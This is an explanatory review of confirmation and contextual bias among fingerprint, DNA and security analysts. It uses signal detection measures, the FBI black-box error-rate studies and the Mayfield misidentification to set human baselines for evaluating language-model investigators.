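# Confirmation bias in forensic examiners and intelligence analysts as a human baseline for language-model investigators

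## What it means to measure how often investigators are misled

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on it since the 1950s. A smaller literature covers professional investigators: forensic examiners, intelligence analysts, and the security analysts who watch company networks for intruders. Their error rates now also matter because companies are building language models that do similar work, and judging such a model requires a human baseline, which is a measured level of human performance on the task.

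A fingerprint examiner might be asked to decide whether a smudged print from a crime scene and a clean print from a suspect came from the same finger. If a detective mentions beforehand that the suspect has confessed, the prints are unchanged, but she now expects a match. She may then see a smudge where she might otherwise have counted a discrepancy.

Confirmation bias does not require bad faith. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, contrasts it with a prosecutor knowingly building a one-sided case. People with confirmation bias select and weigh evidence one-sidedly without noticing, sometimes even when they have no stake in the hypothesis.

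The confession also makes this a case of contextual bias, in which other information about a case changes how somebody perceives or judges the evidence. The forensic lexicon of NIST, the US standards institute, also includes the collection of evidence in its entry for *bias, contextual*. *Justice at Risk*, a study of legal decision-makers, treats contextual bias as one type of confirmation bias, which fits the fingerprint story reasonably well. Distinguishing the two is useful for measurement, because an experimenter can provide or withhold a confession but not a belief.

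Confirmation bias also affects the search for evidence, and an analyst who chooses which logs to open does much more searching than an examiner who is given two images to compare. Nickerson describes a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason that shows how a search can go wrong. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and must find the rule they follow by proposing other triplets. Someone who suspects "successive even numbers" and tries only triplets like 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 will hear "yes" every time and never learn that the rule is any three increasing numbers.

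### When information is irrelevant

Examiners need some context. A print from a curved bottle may look distorted, and an examiner who does not know about the bottle may take the distortion for a real difference. The US National Commission on Forensic Science, in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, proposed a test for telling useful context from the other sort, and adopted it, according to the Department of Justice, in December 2015. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, writes the test as a pair of equations. Let E be what the examiner observes in the two prints, H the hypothesis that they have the same source, A the alternative that they have different sources, and CI the contextual information. CI counts as task-irrelevant when both of these equations hold:

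p(E|H,CI) = p(E|H)

p(E|A,CI) = p(E|A)

The equations mean that the information doesn't change the probability of seeing these prints, whether one finger made both or two fingers did. If either equation fails, the information is relevant. The first equation fails for the curved bottle, because the curve makes a distorted print more probable even when one finger made both prints. Both equations hold for the confession. If the suspect left the print, the two images should look alike whether or not he confessed, and if he didn't leave it, his confession doesn't make them more likely to look alike.

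A confession is "irrelevant" here only in the sense that it doesn't change the likelihood ratio of the prints, p(E|H)/p(E|A), which is how many times more probable the finding is under hypothesis H than under hypothesis A. It may still be excellent evidence of guilt. Suppose the ratio is 100, so that the prints multiply the odds by 100 with or without the confession. If the rest of the case puts the odds at 10 to 1 against the suspect being the source, the prints bring them to 10 to 1 in favour. If the confession first moves the odds to 10 to 1 in favour, the prints bring them to 1,000 to 1.

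Examiners who rely on confessions that are mostly true will be right more often, and some researchers conclude that examiners should therefore use such context. Thompson replies that this can mislead the jury. Jurors hear about the confession and then about a fingerprint match that they assume is independent of it, so they count the confession twice. An examiner can thus become more accurate while the court that relies on her becomes less accurate, which Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox. Showing that context influenced a judgment therefore does not show that the judgment was wrong.

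The test also depends on the task. The Commission allows the use of witness statements in deciding what to collect at a crime scene, but not in comparing prints. An investigator who has to say what happened overall, as security analysts often do, can properly use much more of the file.

### Context, deception and false alarms

Researchers who study forensic examiners have mostly looked at context that is true but irrelevant, such as a suspect's confession, rather than information invented to fool the examiner. The examiners studied include people who compare fingerprints, interpret DNA mixtures or search a suspect's computer.

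Investigators can also be misled by an adversary. Denial and deception means hiding true information from an opponent's analysts and feeding them false information, and intelligence services are the professionals whose record can be examined here. Digital forensic examiners face a version of it when somebody has planted traces on a disk. The relevance test offers no protection, because a laboratory can hide a confession from its examiners, but a forged document is part of E, the evidence that the analyst is supposed to study. She sets p(E|A) too low, because she thinks the document would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false, when a competent opponent would have made sure that she found it.

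Security analysts can make mistakes even when nobody has given them a misleading story or forged evidence. Their daily work is alert triage, which means deciding which automated warnings are real and need investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes security operations centres (SOCs) that process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Many of the alerts are what the paper calls benign triggers, where the detection rule correctly spotted a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate.

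When real attacks are rare, even a good analyst can escalate more false alarms than attacks. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, and that she catches nine in ten of those but wrongly escalates one in ten of the harmless alerts. She then passes on 9 attacks and 99 false alarms. *ProvAgent* (2026) adds that ruling out false positives for long periods can tire analysts and make them less vigilant, in which case a large number of false positives would also cause them to miss more attacks.

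### Two kinds of study

A black-box study gives practitioners cases with known answers and scores only their conclusions, not their reasoning. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, describe the usual design. Researchers assemble pairs of samples whose origins they know but the examiners do not. Each examiner reports an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. The false positive rate is the share of different-source pairs that examiners call a match, and the false negative rate is the share of same-source pairs that they call different. Both rates can depend heavily on how researchers treat inconclusive results. If examiners see some pairs twice, researchers can also calculate repeatability, which is how often an examiner reaches the same conclusion both times. *Explosive detection canines in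 the field* applies the same design to sniffer dogs and their handlers.

A biasing experiment keeps the evidence the same and varies the accompanying information. One group of examiners might get two prints with a confession while another gets the same prints with an alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes another design, in which the experimenter gives examiners prints they have judged before, with a new story attached. The result is a change rate, the share of judgments that differ.

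Neither number can be converted into the other. The packet in a black-box study normally contains no confession, so the study's error rate doesn't show how a confession would affect examiners. The rate may not even apply to ordinary casework without a confession, because examiners decide for themselves how much similarity is enough. Thompson sees good reason to doubt that they use the same threshold in a test as on the job. One remedy he cites, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, is to mix samples of known origin into routine casework so that examiners don't know when researchers are studying them.

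A change rate counts an examiner who moves from a wrong answer to a right one the same as one who moves the other way, and with prints from old cases, nobody may know which answer was right. It also needs a control, because people sometimes reverse themselves on a second look without any new story. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, separates such random noise from systematic bias. A change rate of 20% is alarming if only 2% of judgments change on a second look without a new story, but it is weak evidence of bias if 18% do. An experiment could address both problems by varying the story over prints of known origin and including a no-story condition for comparison.

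### Discrimination and the decision threshold

Error rates depend on both how well someone can tell matches from non-matches and how readily she says "match". Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, give the example of a disease that 1% of people have. A doctor who tells every patient that they are healthy is right 99% of the time but misses every case. Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate a person's ability to tell matches from non-matches from her readiness to say "match".

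If the examiner scored many print pairs for similarity, the scores for pairs from different fingers would form a bell curve around some low score, and the scores for pairs from the same finger would form a second bell curve further to the right. The curves would overlap, because two prints from the same finger can look different when one is distorted, and prints from different people can look alike. Her discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. Her decision threshold is a vertical line on this graph, and she reports a match for every pair to the right of it.

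A same-finger pair is a hit if it falls to the right of the line and a miss if it falls to the left. A different-finger pair that falls to the right is a false alarm. If she moves the line left, she gets more hits but also more false alarms, and no position in the overlap avoids both misses and false alarms.

Two rates are enough to estimate both quantities:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

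c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the center of a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The second quantity, c, locates the threshold. It is zero when the threshold is midway between the peaks, positive for a judge who is cautious about saying "match" and negative for one who says it quickly. The same two formulas apply whenever people sort cases into two categories. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* uses them for doctors who read scans of salivary glands.

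Here are invented figures for an examiner who judges 100 pairs of prints from the same finger and 100 pairs from different fingers, once with no information about the case and once after hearing of a confession in every case.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No story | 84 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 2.0 | 0 |
| After a confession | 93 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

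The examiner can tell prints apart as well as before, and her overall accuracy drops only from 84% to 81%. But her false identifications have nearly doubled, which makes a reported match weaker evidence in court. She used to be 5.25 times as likely to report a match for a same-finger pair as for a different-finger pair (84 divided by 16), and now she is only 3 times as likely. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes this type of shift, in which an examiner unconsciously lowers the threshold for reporting a match after seeing photographs of mutilated victims. Thompson, who fitted the two curves to data from real fingerprint examiners, treats the shift as the main way context causes harm.

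The confession could also affect her decisions without moving her threshold. Dror argues that expectations affect what people see as well as what they decide. If the confession changed how similar the prints looked to her, and the size of the change varied from pair to pair, the curves would spread and d′ would fall. We can't tell from the change rate alone whether this happened or her threshold moved.

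The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width and a single threshold, but an examiner who may answer "inconclusive" has two thresholds. Also, z is infinite at 0 and 1, so d′ has no finite value when an expert makes no false identifications in a short test. A common fix, used by Robson and colleagues, replaces a rate of zero with 0.5/n, where n is the number of different-source pairs. The rate becomes 0.025 with 20 such pairs and 0.0025 with 200. An examiner who makes no false identifications therefore gets a d′ about 0.85 higher on the longer test, purely because it has more pairs.

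### Language models as investigators

A language-model investigator is a language model, usually with tools, that reads evidence such as logs, files or code and reaches a conclusion about what happened. Tsegai and colleagues test a version that starts with only a single alert. The model chooses which logs to search, reads the results, and can search again before it dismisses the alert or escalates it to a human. A wrong dismissal is the worse error because nobody may look at that alert again.

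Human analysts go through much the same steps. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Google, where an automated alert or an employee's report opens a ticket and analysts record suspicious addresses, their actions and their hypotheses as they work. Some of those hypotheses are out of date by the time the ticket closes. Kramer and colleagues used their model only for the last step, writing the summary. A model that investigates from such a ticket reads the analysts' hypotheses along with the evidence, much as the examiner heard about the confession, and the logs may contain material an attacker deliberately left there. Dror calls it a fallacy that AI protects against bias simply because it is AI.

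Developers of language-model investigators cite human error rates both to justify building them and to judge their performance. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) starts from the observation that overwhelmed analysts can often investigate only a limited number of their alerts. For judging performance, a miss rate of one attack in twenty is hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks human analysts miss. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) therefore compare their agent with estimates for human analysts in *SIR-Bench*, a test of incident-response agents from Amazon Web Services. They use two rates, the share of real incidents detected and the share of false alarms rejected, because an agent that called every alert an attack would be useless despite scoring 100% on detection.

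## Fingerprint examiners' error rates without misleading information

Police and courts used fingerprints for over a hundred years before anyone ran a large test of examiners' accuracy. The test came about partly because in 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American with no connection to the attack, and detained him. An internal FBI committee later recommended a black-box study, according to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), and the Bureau ran one with Noblis, a scientific nonprofit.

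### The 2011 study

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested 169 practicing examiners, most of them volunteers, with a median of ten years' experience. Each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair had a latent print, left unintentionally on an object, and a reference print taken from a known person. Examiners first decided whether the latent was good enough to use. If it was, they saw the reference print and answered "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive". The researchers told them nothing about a crime or a suspect, or about how many of the pairs matched.

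To make the pairs difficult, the researchers found most of the nonmatching reference prints by searching an FBI database of 580 million fingers for close lookalikes, and took the rest from a neighboring finger of the same person.

Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of nonmatching pairs, a false positive rate of about 0.15%. They wrongly excluded 450 of 5,969 matching pairs, a false negative rate of 7.5%. Only five examiners made a false identification, while 85% made at least one wrong exclusion. Ulery and colleagues suggest that the gap is partly due to a culture among examiners that treats false identifications as the more serious error.

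The estimated rate is imprecise because it is based on only six errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06% to 0.3%, and Ulery and colleagues warn that it is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that all decisions are independent when many involve the same examiner or print. One examiner made two of the six errors on consecutive comparisons.

### The 2025 study

The FBI has since moved to a larger search system. Noblis (2022) explained in *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* that this called for a new test because the current database covers 1.28 billion fingers, so a search may turn up strangers' prints that are more similar to the latent than before.

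In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) assigned 156 examiners 100 pairs of prints each, 80 nonmatching and 20 matching, from a pool of 300 pairs. Not everyone finished, so the study collected 14,224 responses. In *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, To and Cuellar (2026) report that 2,830 of these were on matching pairs and 11,394 on nonmatching pairs.

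| Response | Matching pairs | Nonmatching pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | 62.6% (correct) | 0.2% (wrong) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (wrong) | 69.8% (correct) |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value (latent too poor to compare) | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The false negative rate seems to be 4.2% if we count all responses on matching pairs, but a third of those responses were "inconclusive" or "no value", which can't be wrong exclusions. Among definite conclusions, the rate is 4.2/(62.6 + 4.2), or about 6.3%.

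The same choice explains why people quote two false positive rates for this study. Examiners made 23 false identifications, according to the notes to a podcast about the study, *Episode 282* (2025). Dividing by all 11,394 responses on nonmatching pairs gives 0.20%, the rate in the paper's abstract. This is the chance that an examiner who receives a nonmatching pair will call it a match. Dividing by the roughly 7,980 definite conclusions gives 0.29%, which is the chance that she will call it a match if she reaches a conclusion.

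The choice of denominator also affects any comparison between the two studies. Here are the rates for both, worked out from the published counts and percentages:

| Denominator | False identifications, 2011 | False identifications, 2025 | Wrong exclusions, 2011 | Wrong exclusions, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All responses | 0.11% | 0.20% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| All except "no value" | 0.12% | 0.24% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
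| Definite conclusions only | 0.15% | 0.29% | 14.2% | 6.3% |

Wrong exclusions made up a slightly smaller share of all responses in 2025, and less than half the earlier share of definite conclusions. The prints also differed, so neither comparison is enough to conclude that examiners had improved.

False identifications look about twice as common in 2025 as in 2011 whichever denominator we use, but one participant made 13 of the 23. Without those 13, the rate over all responses would be about 0.09%, slightly below the 2011 figure, and Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues found no evidence of an increase. The average also describes individual examiners poorly. If that participant completed all 80 nonmatching pairs, he or she called about one in six of them a match, while at least 145 of the other 155 examiners made no false identifications.

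The 7.5% figure from 2011 is the share of matching pairs that examiners excluded. The National Institute of Justice's summary misdescribes it as the share of exclusions that were wrong. That share was 11% (450 of 4,072) among comparisons where the examiner judged the latent print good enough for an identification.

The 11% depends on the mix of pairs, and 59% of those comparisons involved matching prints. If fewer pairs match, an exclusion is more likely to be right and an identification is more likely to be wrong. At the 2011 error rates, if only one pair in a hundred matched, about one identification in five would be false.

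### What to do with "inconclusive"

Researchers disagree about whether an inconclusive answer can be an error. The original reports usually treat these answers as correct, counting them in the total but not as errors. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, recalculated the 2011 rates under other rules. The false positive rate is 0.1% if inconclusive answers count as correct, 0.2% if we ignore them and 21% if they all count as wrong. Under the same three rules, the false negative rate is 7.5%, 14.2% and 55%.

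Counting every inconclusive answer as wrong is too harsh, as Luby and Kadane acknowledge, because some prints are too poor for anybody to judge. But counting them all as correct rewards examiners for avoiding hard decisions. One participant in the 2011 study made no wrong exclusions, but correctly excluded only 5% of nonmatching pairs and identified only 16% of matching ones.

Luby and Kadane propose looking at how the inconclusive answers are distributed. If eight examiners judge the same four pairs, a quarter of their answers could be inconclusive because two examiners answered "inconclusive" every time and the other six never did, or because all eight gave that answer on the same pair and on no other. The first pattern reflects the examiners, and the second reflects the pair. Luby and Kadane would therefore treat a share of the inconclusive answers as potential errors, and set that share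 by how much of the variation lies between examiners rather than between pairs.

In 2011, Ulery and colleagues thought that the images mattered more than the examiners, but the examiners clearly mattered too. Examiners failed to make an identification that at least one colleague made in 23% of decisions on matching pairs, and failed to make one that most of their colleagues made in only 4.8%. How many of these missed identifications were avoidable depends on whether we expect an examiner to match her best colleague or the majority.

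### Shared errors and changed decisions

No two examiners made the same false identification in either study. Ulery and colleagues infer that blind verification, in which a second examiner judges the prints without knowing the first examiner's answer, should be very good at catching such errors.

Checking by a second examiner is less reliable for wrong exclusions. In the 2025 study, other examiners repeated 15% of them. In the 2011 study, examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of the matching pairs they received. If these errors were independent, two examiners would both exclude a matching pair about 0.3% of the time (5.3% of 5.3%). Ulery and colleagues estimate that the actual rate would be higher, at 0.85%, because many examiners make mistakes on the same prints. Thirteen of 29 examiners wrongly excluded a pair in which the finger had apparently twisted while leaving the latent, and 15 of 18 wrongly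 excluded another in which the reference print was badly distorted. Shared errors would similarly limit the value of having one language model check another.

Examiners also disagree with their own earlier conclusions about the same prints about 10% of the time, according to Thompson. The figure comes from *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), which retested 72 of the original participants after about seven months. Each examiner got 25 pairs from the first test, without being told that they had seen the prints before. They repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions.

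The 10% is a fair summary for definite conclusions, but it hides some variation. On nonmatching pairs chosen at random, examiners changed 91 of 645 answers, or 14%, and all of those changes were between an exclusion and no conclusion. Reversals between identification and exclusion were more common on matching pairs, where examiners changed 9 of 265 correct identifications to wrong exclusions the second time.

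Examiners were much less consistent on difficult comparisons. They repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated as medium or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated as difficult. For exclusions, the rate fell from 88% to 70%. About three in ten definite conclusions on hard pairs therefore change with no new information, which is a lot of noise for any biasing experiment that uses such pairs.

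The time between viewings seems to have had little effect on whether examiners repeated their decisions. Examiners who saw the same latent print twice within days during the first test repeated 92.2% of their decisions about whether it was good enough for an identification. After seven months the figure was 89.7%.

Examiners mostly did not repeat their errors. The retests included four of the six false identifications, and examiners repeated none of them. They repeated 68 of 226 wrong exclusions, or 30%. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made the same wrong exclusion only 19% of the time, so a check by a colleague works better than a second look by the same examiner.

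### Thompson's threshold model

Ulery and colleagues think much of this inconsistency comes from having to give categorical answers about borderline evidence. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) likewise attribute differences among examiners to unstated individual thresholds. Thompson used the 2011 data to estimate the average thresholds.

He assumed the two bell curves of signal detection theory but let them differ in width. To set the scale, he gave the curve for nonmatching pairs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1. The curve for matching pairs then had a mean of 3.52 and an SD of 1.54. Examiners reported an identification when the similarity they perceived was above 2.97, an exclusion when it was below 1.21, and "inconclusive" in between.

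For any identification threshold t, the model gives two rates:

correct identification rate = Φ((3.52 − t)/1.54)

false identification rate = Φ(−t)

Φ gives the proportion of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a given position, so it is the inverse of the function z used to calculate d′. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a reported identification.

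| Threshold t | Correct identifications | False identifications | Likelihood ratio, recomputed | Likelihood ratio, Thompson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.97 | 64% | 0.15% | about 430 | about 500 |
| 2.75 | 69% | 0.30% | about 230 | about 250 |
| 2.00 | 84% | 2.3% | about 37 | 38.7 |

Recomputing from the published parameters gives slightly lower ratios than Thompson reports. At the lowest threshold, for instance, he reports a correct identification rate of 88%, but the parameters imply 84%. The raw 2011 counts also support the lower ratio for the first row, giving about 418. These differences don't affect his argument that the ratio falls quickly as the threshold is lowered. Lowering it by less than a quarter of a standard deviation nearly halves the ratio, because the false identification rate doubles from a very low level, while correct identifications are already common and can't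 rise much.

The starting value is less certain than the rate of decline. Across the confidence interval for false positives, the ratio at the examiners' actual threshold could be anywhere between about 200 and 1,000. Thompson also estimated four parameters from only four independent proportions (two for each kind of pair). A model with that much freedom could fit almost any result, so its good fit isn't evidence for bell curves.

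Thompson then modeled how a lower threshold would affect verdicts. In his simplified legal system, the only other evidence is an eyewitness who identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. Lowering the identification threshold from 3.0 to 2.0, and the exclusion threshold by the same amount, raises the conviction rate from 62.4% to 74.4% for guilty suspects and from 1.6% to 6.3% for innocent ones.

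Whether that is a good trade depends partly on what share of suspects are guilty. Thompson counted a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. On that scale, the highest thresholds he tried gave the best results when 10% of suspects were guilty, and the lowest did when 90% were. He still objects to examiners lowering their thresholds whenever the police seem to have a strong case, because examiners usually know the case only through police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, and because lower thresholds put innocent suspects at greater risk even when they improve the overall score.

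### Examiners who know they are being tested

Thompson's doubt that examiners use the same threshold in a test as on the job applies to the 2011 study, because its participants knew they were being tested. Ulery and colleagues acknowledge that some may have tried especially hard because of recent controversies over fingerprint evidence, while others may have taken the test less seriously than real work. They add that either group may have shifted its thresholds on borderline decisions. We don't know which way the shift would go on average. If examiners used a threshold of 2.75 in casework instead of 2.97, their false positive rate on the same prints would be double the measured rate.

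The rates are also hard to apply elsewhere. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) point out in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* that examiners have no standardized method. The studies measured the results of an unknown mix of personal strategies, so a laboratory can't adopt "the method" that produced a 0.1% false positive rate.

Hiding test cases in routine work would at least address the shift in thresholds. The National Commission on Forensic Science and the American Association for the Advancement of Science have both called for it. Ulery and colleagues agreed in 2011 that participants ideally would not know they were being tested, but saw practical obstacles. A laboratory with fully electronic casework could insert test images, but one that handles physical evidence would also have to fake the objects and their chain of custody.

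Some researchers have begun work on such tests. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics center based at Iowa State University, summarizes a study of blind proficiency testing with latent prints and says this testing could measure the whole system, including the database search that comes before an examiner's comparison. The study covered only prints that were candidates for such a search, and CSAFE recommends that future studies include a full range of images to better reflect casework.

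## Forensic examiners given a misleading case story

Brandon Mayfield's arrest led the FBI to test its fingerprint examiners and is the best-known example of bias in forensic science. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes the case. Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from evidence connected to the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid on March 11, 2004. On March 19, the FBI Laboratory matched it to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and the FBI arrested him on May 6. On May 19, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day.

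### What bias explains in the Mayfield case

Mayfield, a Muslim, alleged in his lawsuit that his religion influenced the examiners. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* rules this out for the original match, because nobody in the laboratory knew his religion at the time. The examiners had his name, an arrest record, and a note that the military had once taken his fingerprints.

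The error began with an unlucky resemblance between Mayfield's print and Daoud's. Terry Green, the first examiner, marked seven features of the Madrid print and searched a database, which returned 20 candidates. Mayfield's print ranked fourth. Ten features of the Madrid print fitted both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. The Inspector General's staff found no earlier report of prints from two people sharing more than eight or nine. Searching a huge database makes such resemblances more likely. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated examiners' mistakes, recalled 25 to 30 false identifications, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search.

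Bias explains what Green did after he noticed the resemblance. He charted 15 matching features, but five did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurred spots that Green read as features only after he had seen something similar in Mayfield's print. He also changed his reading of five of the seven features he had marked before the search, each time to fit Mayfield better. Four of those five original readings had been correct.

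The examiners also counted resemblances in the finest details, such as pores and ridge edges, as evidence, and they attributed differences to distortion. Green's unit chief found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive". The dots appeared in a print Mayfield had given by rolling his finger, but not in the flat print he gave the same day.

All of this bias came from Mayfield's reference print and not from a story about him, which makes it harder to prevent. A laboratory can keep a confession from its examiners, but they eventually have to see the reference print, so the laboratory can only control when they see it.

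The evidence about other influences is mixed. A panel of outside experts convened by the FBI soon after the error blamed the pressure of a famous case and the second and third examiners' knowledge of Green's conclusion. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence for either explanation. Green had searched for seven other prints from the same attack under the same pressure without identifying anybody. Kenneth Moses, an expert appointed by the court, also matched the print to Mayfield, although he had no FBI colleagues to please. But Moses knew the FBI's conclusion and later said that his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so his mistake is poor evidence that expectations played no part. The unit chief admitted that his colleagues' conclusions had biased his own review.

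By April 13, when the Spanish police reported that Mayfield's prints did not match, the examiners had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. The unit chief conceded that they might have been more skeptical about the match if it had pointed to somebody like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising. The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's religion and legal work likely contributed to the examiners' failure to reconsider, but that the laboratory's overconfidence and the resemblance between the prints mattered more.

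### Five experts and the Madrid story

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year but didn't know when. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for an opinion based only on the prints. Each pair was actually one that the same expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier.

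Only one expert called the pair a match again. Three said the prints did not match, and one said they contained too little information to decide.

The design has two strengths. The experts believed they were doing ordinary work, so they could not have behaved differently because they knew it was a test. Two other experts had also judged all five pairs to be matches without hearing any story, so the three exclusions were probably errors rather than corrections of earlier mistakes.

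But each expert judged only one pair, there was no control group, and the 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from about 38% to 96%. Dror and colleagues argue that the result would be worrying even if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the additional ones had changed their minds, since roughly 10% would still have been susceptible. However, examiners change definite conclusions at least that often when they are given no story.

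The 2012 retest of FBI study participants is a better comparison. Those examiners failed to repeat 31% of the identifications they had rated as difficult. If each of the five experts had a 31% chance of changing their decision without a story, four or more would do so only about 3% of the time. The Madrid story therefore very likely changed some of the decisions. It was also extreme, because it gave the answer to any expert who believed it. The experiment is good evidence that context can override an expert's judgment, but it is little help in estimating how often ordinary case information does so.

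### Where the 17% comes from

Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, used more ordinary stories and added a control condition. Six experts each judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, for a total of 48 trials. They had originally called half of the pairs matches and half exclusions. According to a news report reproduced by LCCSA, an association of London criminal lawyers, four of each expert's pairs came with false information that contradicted the earlier decision. For example, the expert might be told that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

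The experts changed six of their 48 decisions. Later papers usually report that examiners changed 17% of their judgments after hearing a misleading story. That percentage covers only the 24 trials with a story, where it corresponds to four changes, so the other two must have come from the control trials.

| | Trials | Changed decisions | Change rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
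| Misleading story | 24 | 4 | 17% | 7% to 36% |
| No story | 24 | 2 | 8% | 2% to 26% |

This is weak evidence that the stories had any effect. If the six changes had fallen at random among the 48 trials, at least four would have landed in the half with stories about a third of the time. That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the trials as independent, when one expert made three of the six changes and two of the six experts made none.

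The 17% is a misleading human baseline without the 8%. The best estimate of the stories' effect is the difference, about 8 percentage points, and the experiment was too small to distinguish that from zero. Dror and Charlton also observed that changes were most common on difficult pairs, as they were in the larger retest without any story.

### A DNA mixture from a real case

A sample containing several people's DNA can be hard to interpret, despite DNA evidence's reputation for objectivity. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used such a sample from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had testified against other men in return for a lighter sentence. Under state law, the prosecution could use his testimony only if other evidence supported it. The laboratory's analysts, who knew about the testimony, concluded that one of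 the men he had named could not be excluded as a contributor to the sample.

Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at another government laboratory without telling them about the case. The analysts had an average of nine years' experience. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

The 17 analysts worked in the same laboratory under the same guidelines, so the differences in their answers show that interpreting this mixture was partly subjective. Dror and Hampikian also cite work by John Butler of NIST, who sent identical mixture data to many laboratories. The laboratories' estimates of how rare a matching profile would be ranged from about 1 in 430,000 to 1 in 1.2 quadrillion, a nearly three-billion-fold difference.

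The evidence for bias is much weaker. The study did not randomly assign analysts to hear about the testimony. It compared 17 analysts who had not heard about it with one laboratory's conclusion, reached by analysts who had. Those original analysts may also have differed from the 17 in training, local rules, or caution about excluding anybody. An analyst drawn at random from the 17 would have had a 1 in 17 chance of agreeing with the original conclusion, which is low but not negligible for a single case that the researchers chose themselves. To isolate the effect of the testimony, they would have needed a second group from the same laboratory as the 17 who heard about it.

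Dror and Hampikian write that the context "appears to have influenced" the interpretation, and that firm conclusions are hard to draw from real casework. Some later descriptions drop this caution. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, by Stewart and Kukucka, reports that DNA analysts formed different opinions if they knew about the plea bargain.

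### The 2019 review

In 2019, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, published a systematic review of experiments on confirmation bias in forensic examiners. They found 29 studies covering 14 forensic disciplines, according to a CSAFE post by the project's researchers. Eleven of the studies were on fingerprints, and no other discipline had more than three. In one of the non-fingerprint studies, researchers tested whether the clothes found with a skeleton affected anthropologists' judgment of its sex.

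The most useful counts cover studies of practitioners and trainees:

| Possible source of bias | Studies that found an effect |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the suspect or the crime | 9 of 11 |
| How the examiner receives reference samples | 4 of 4 |
| Knowledge of somebody else's earlier conclusion | 4 of 4 |

These counts support the claim that examiners are susceptible to bias, but they don't measure how large the effects are. A study in which 5% of decisions changed counts the same as one in which 80% did. The counts would also be inflated if researchers published positive results more readily than null ones.

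Cooper and Meterko judged two of the 29 studies too flawed to provide useful evidence. In *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, Curley, Munro and colleagues list the wider problems the reviewers found. Many samples were small, and some researchers used statistical tests on too few observations for the tests to be valid. Participants also differed in how much they knew about the experiment's purpose, so some may have guessed what the researchers wanted.

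None of the studies described how the researchers randomized participants. Curley, Munro and colleagues conclude that the studies "are not proper experiments", which goes too far, because researchers can randomize properly without reporting how. But readers can't check the method, and with samples this small, poor randomization could easily produce an apparent effect.

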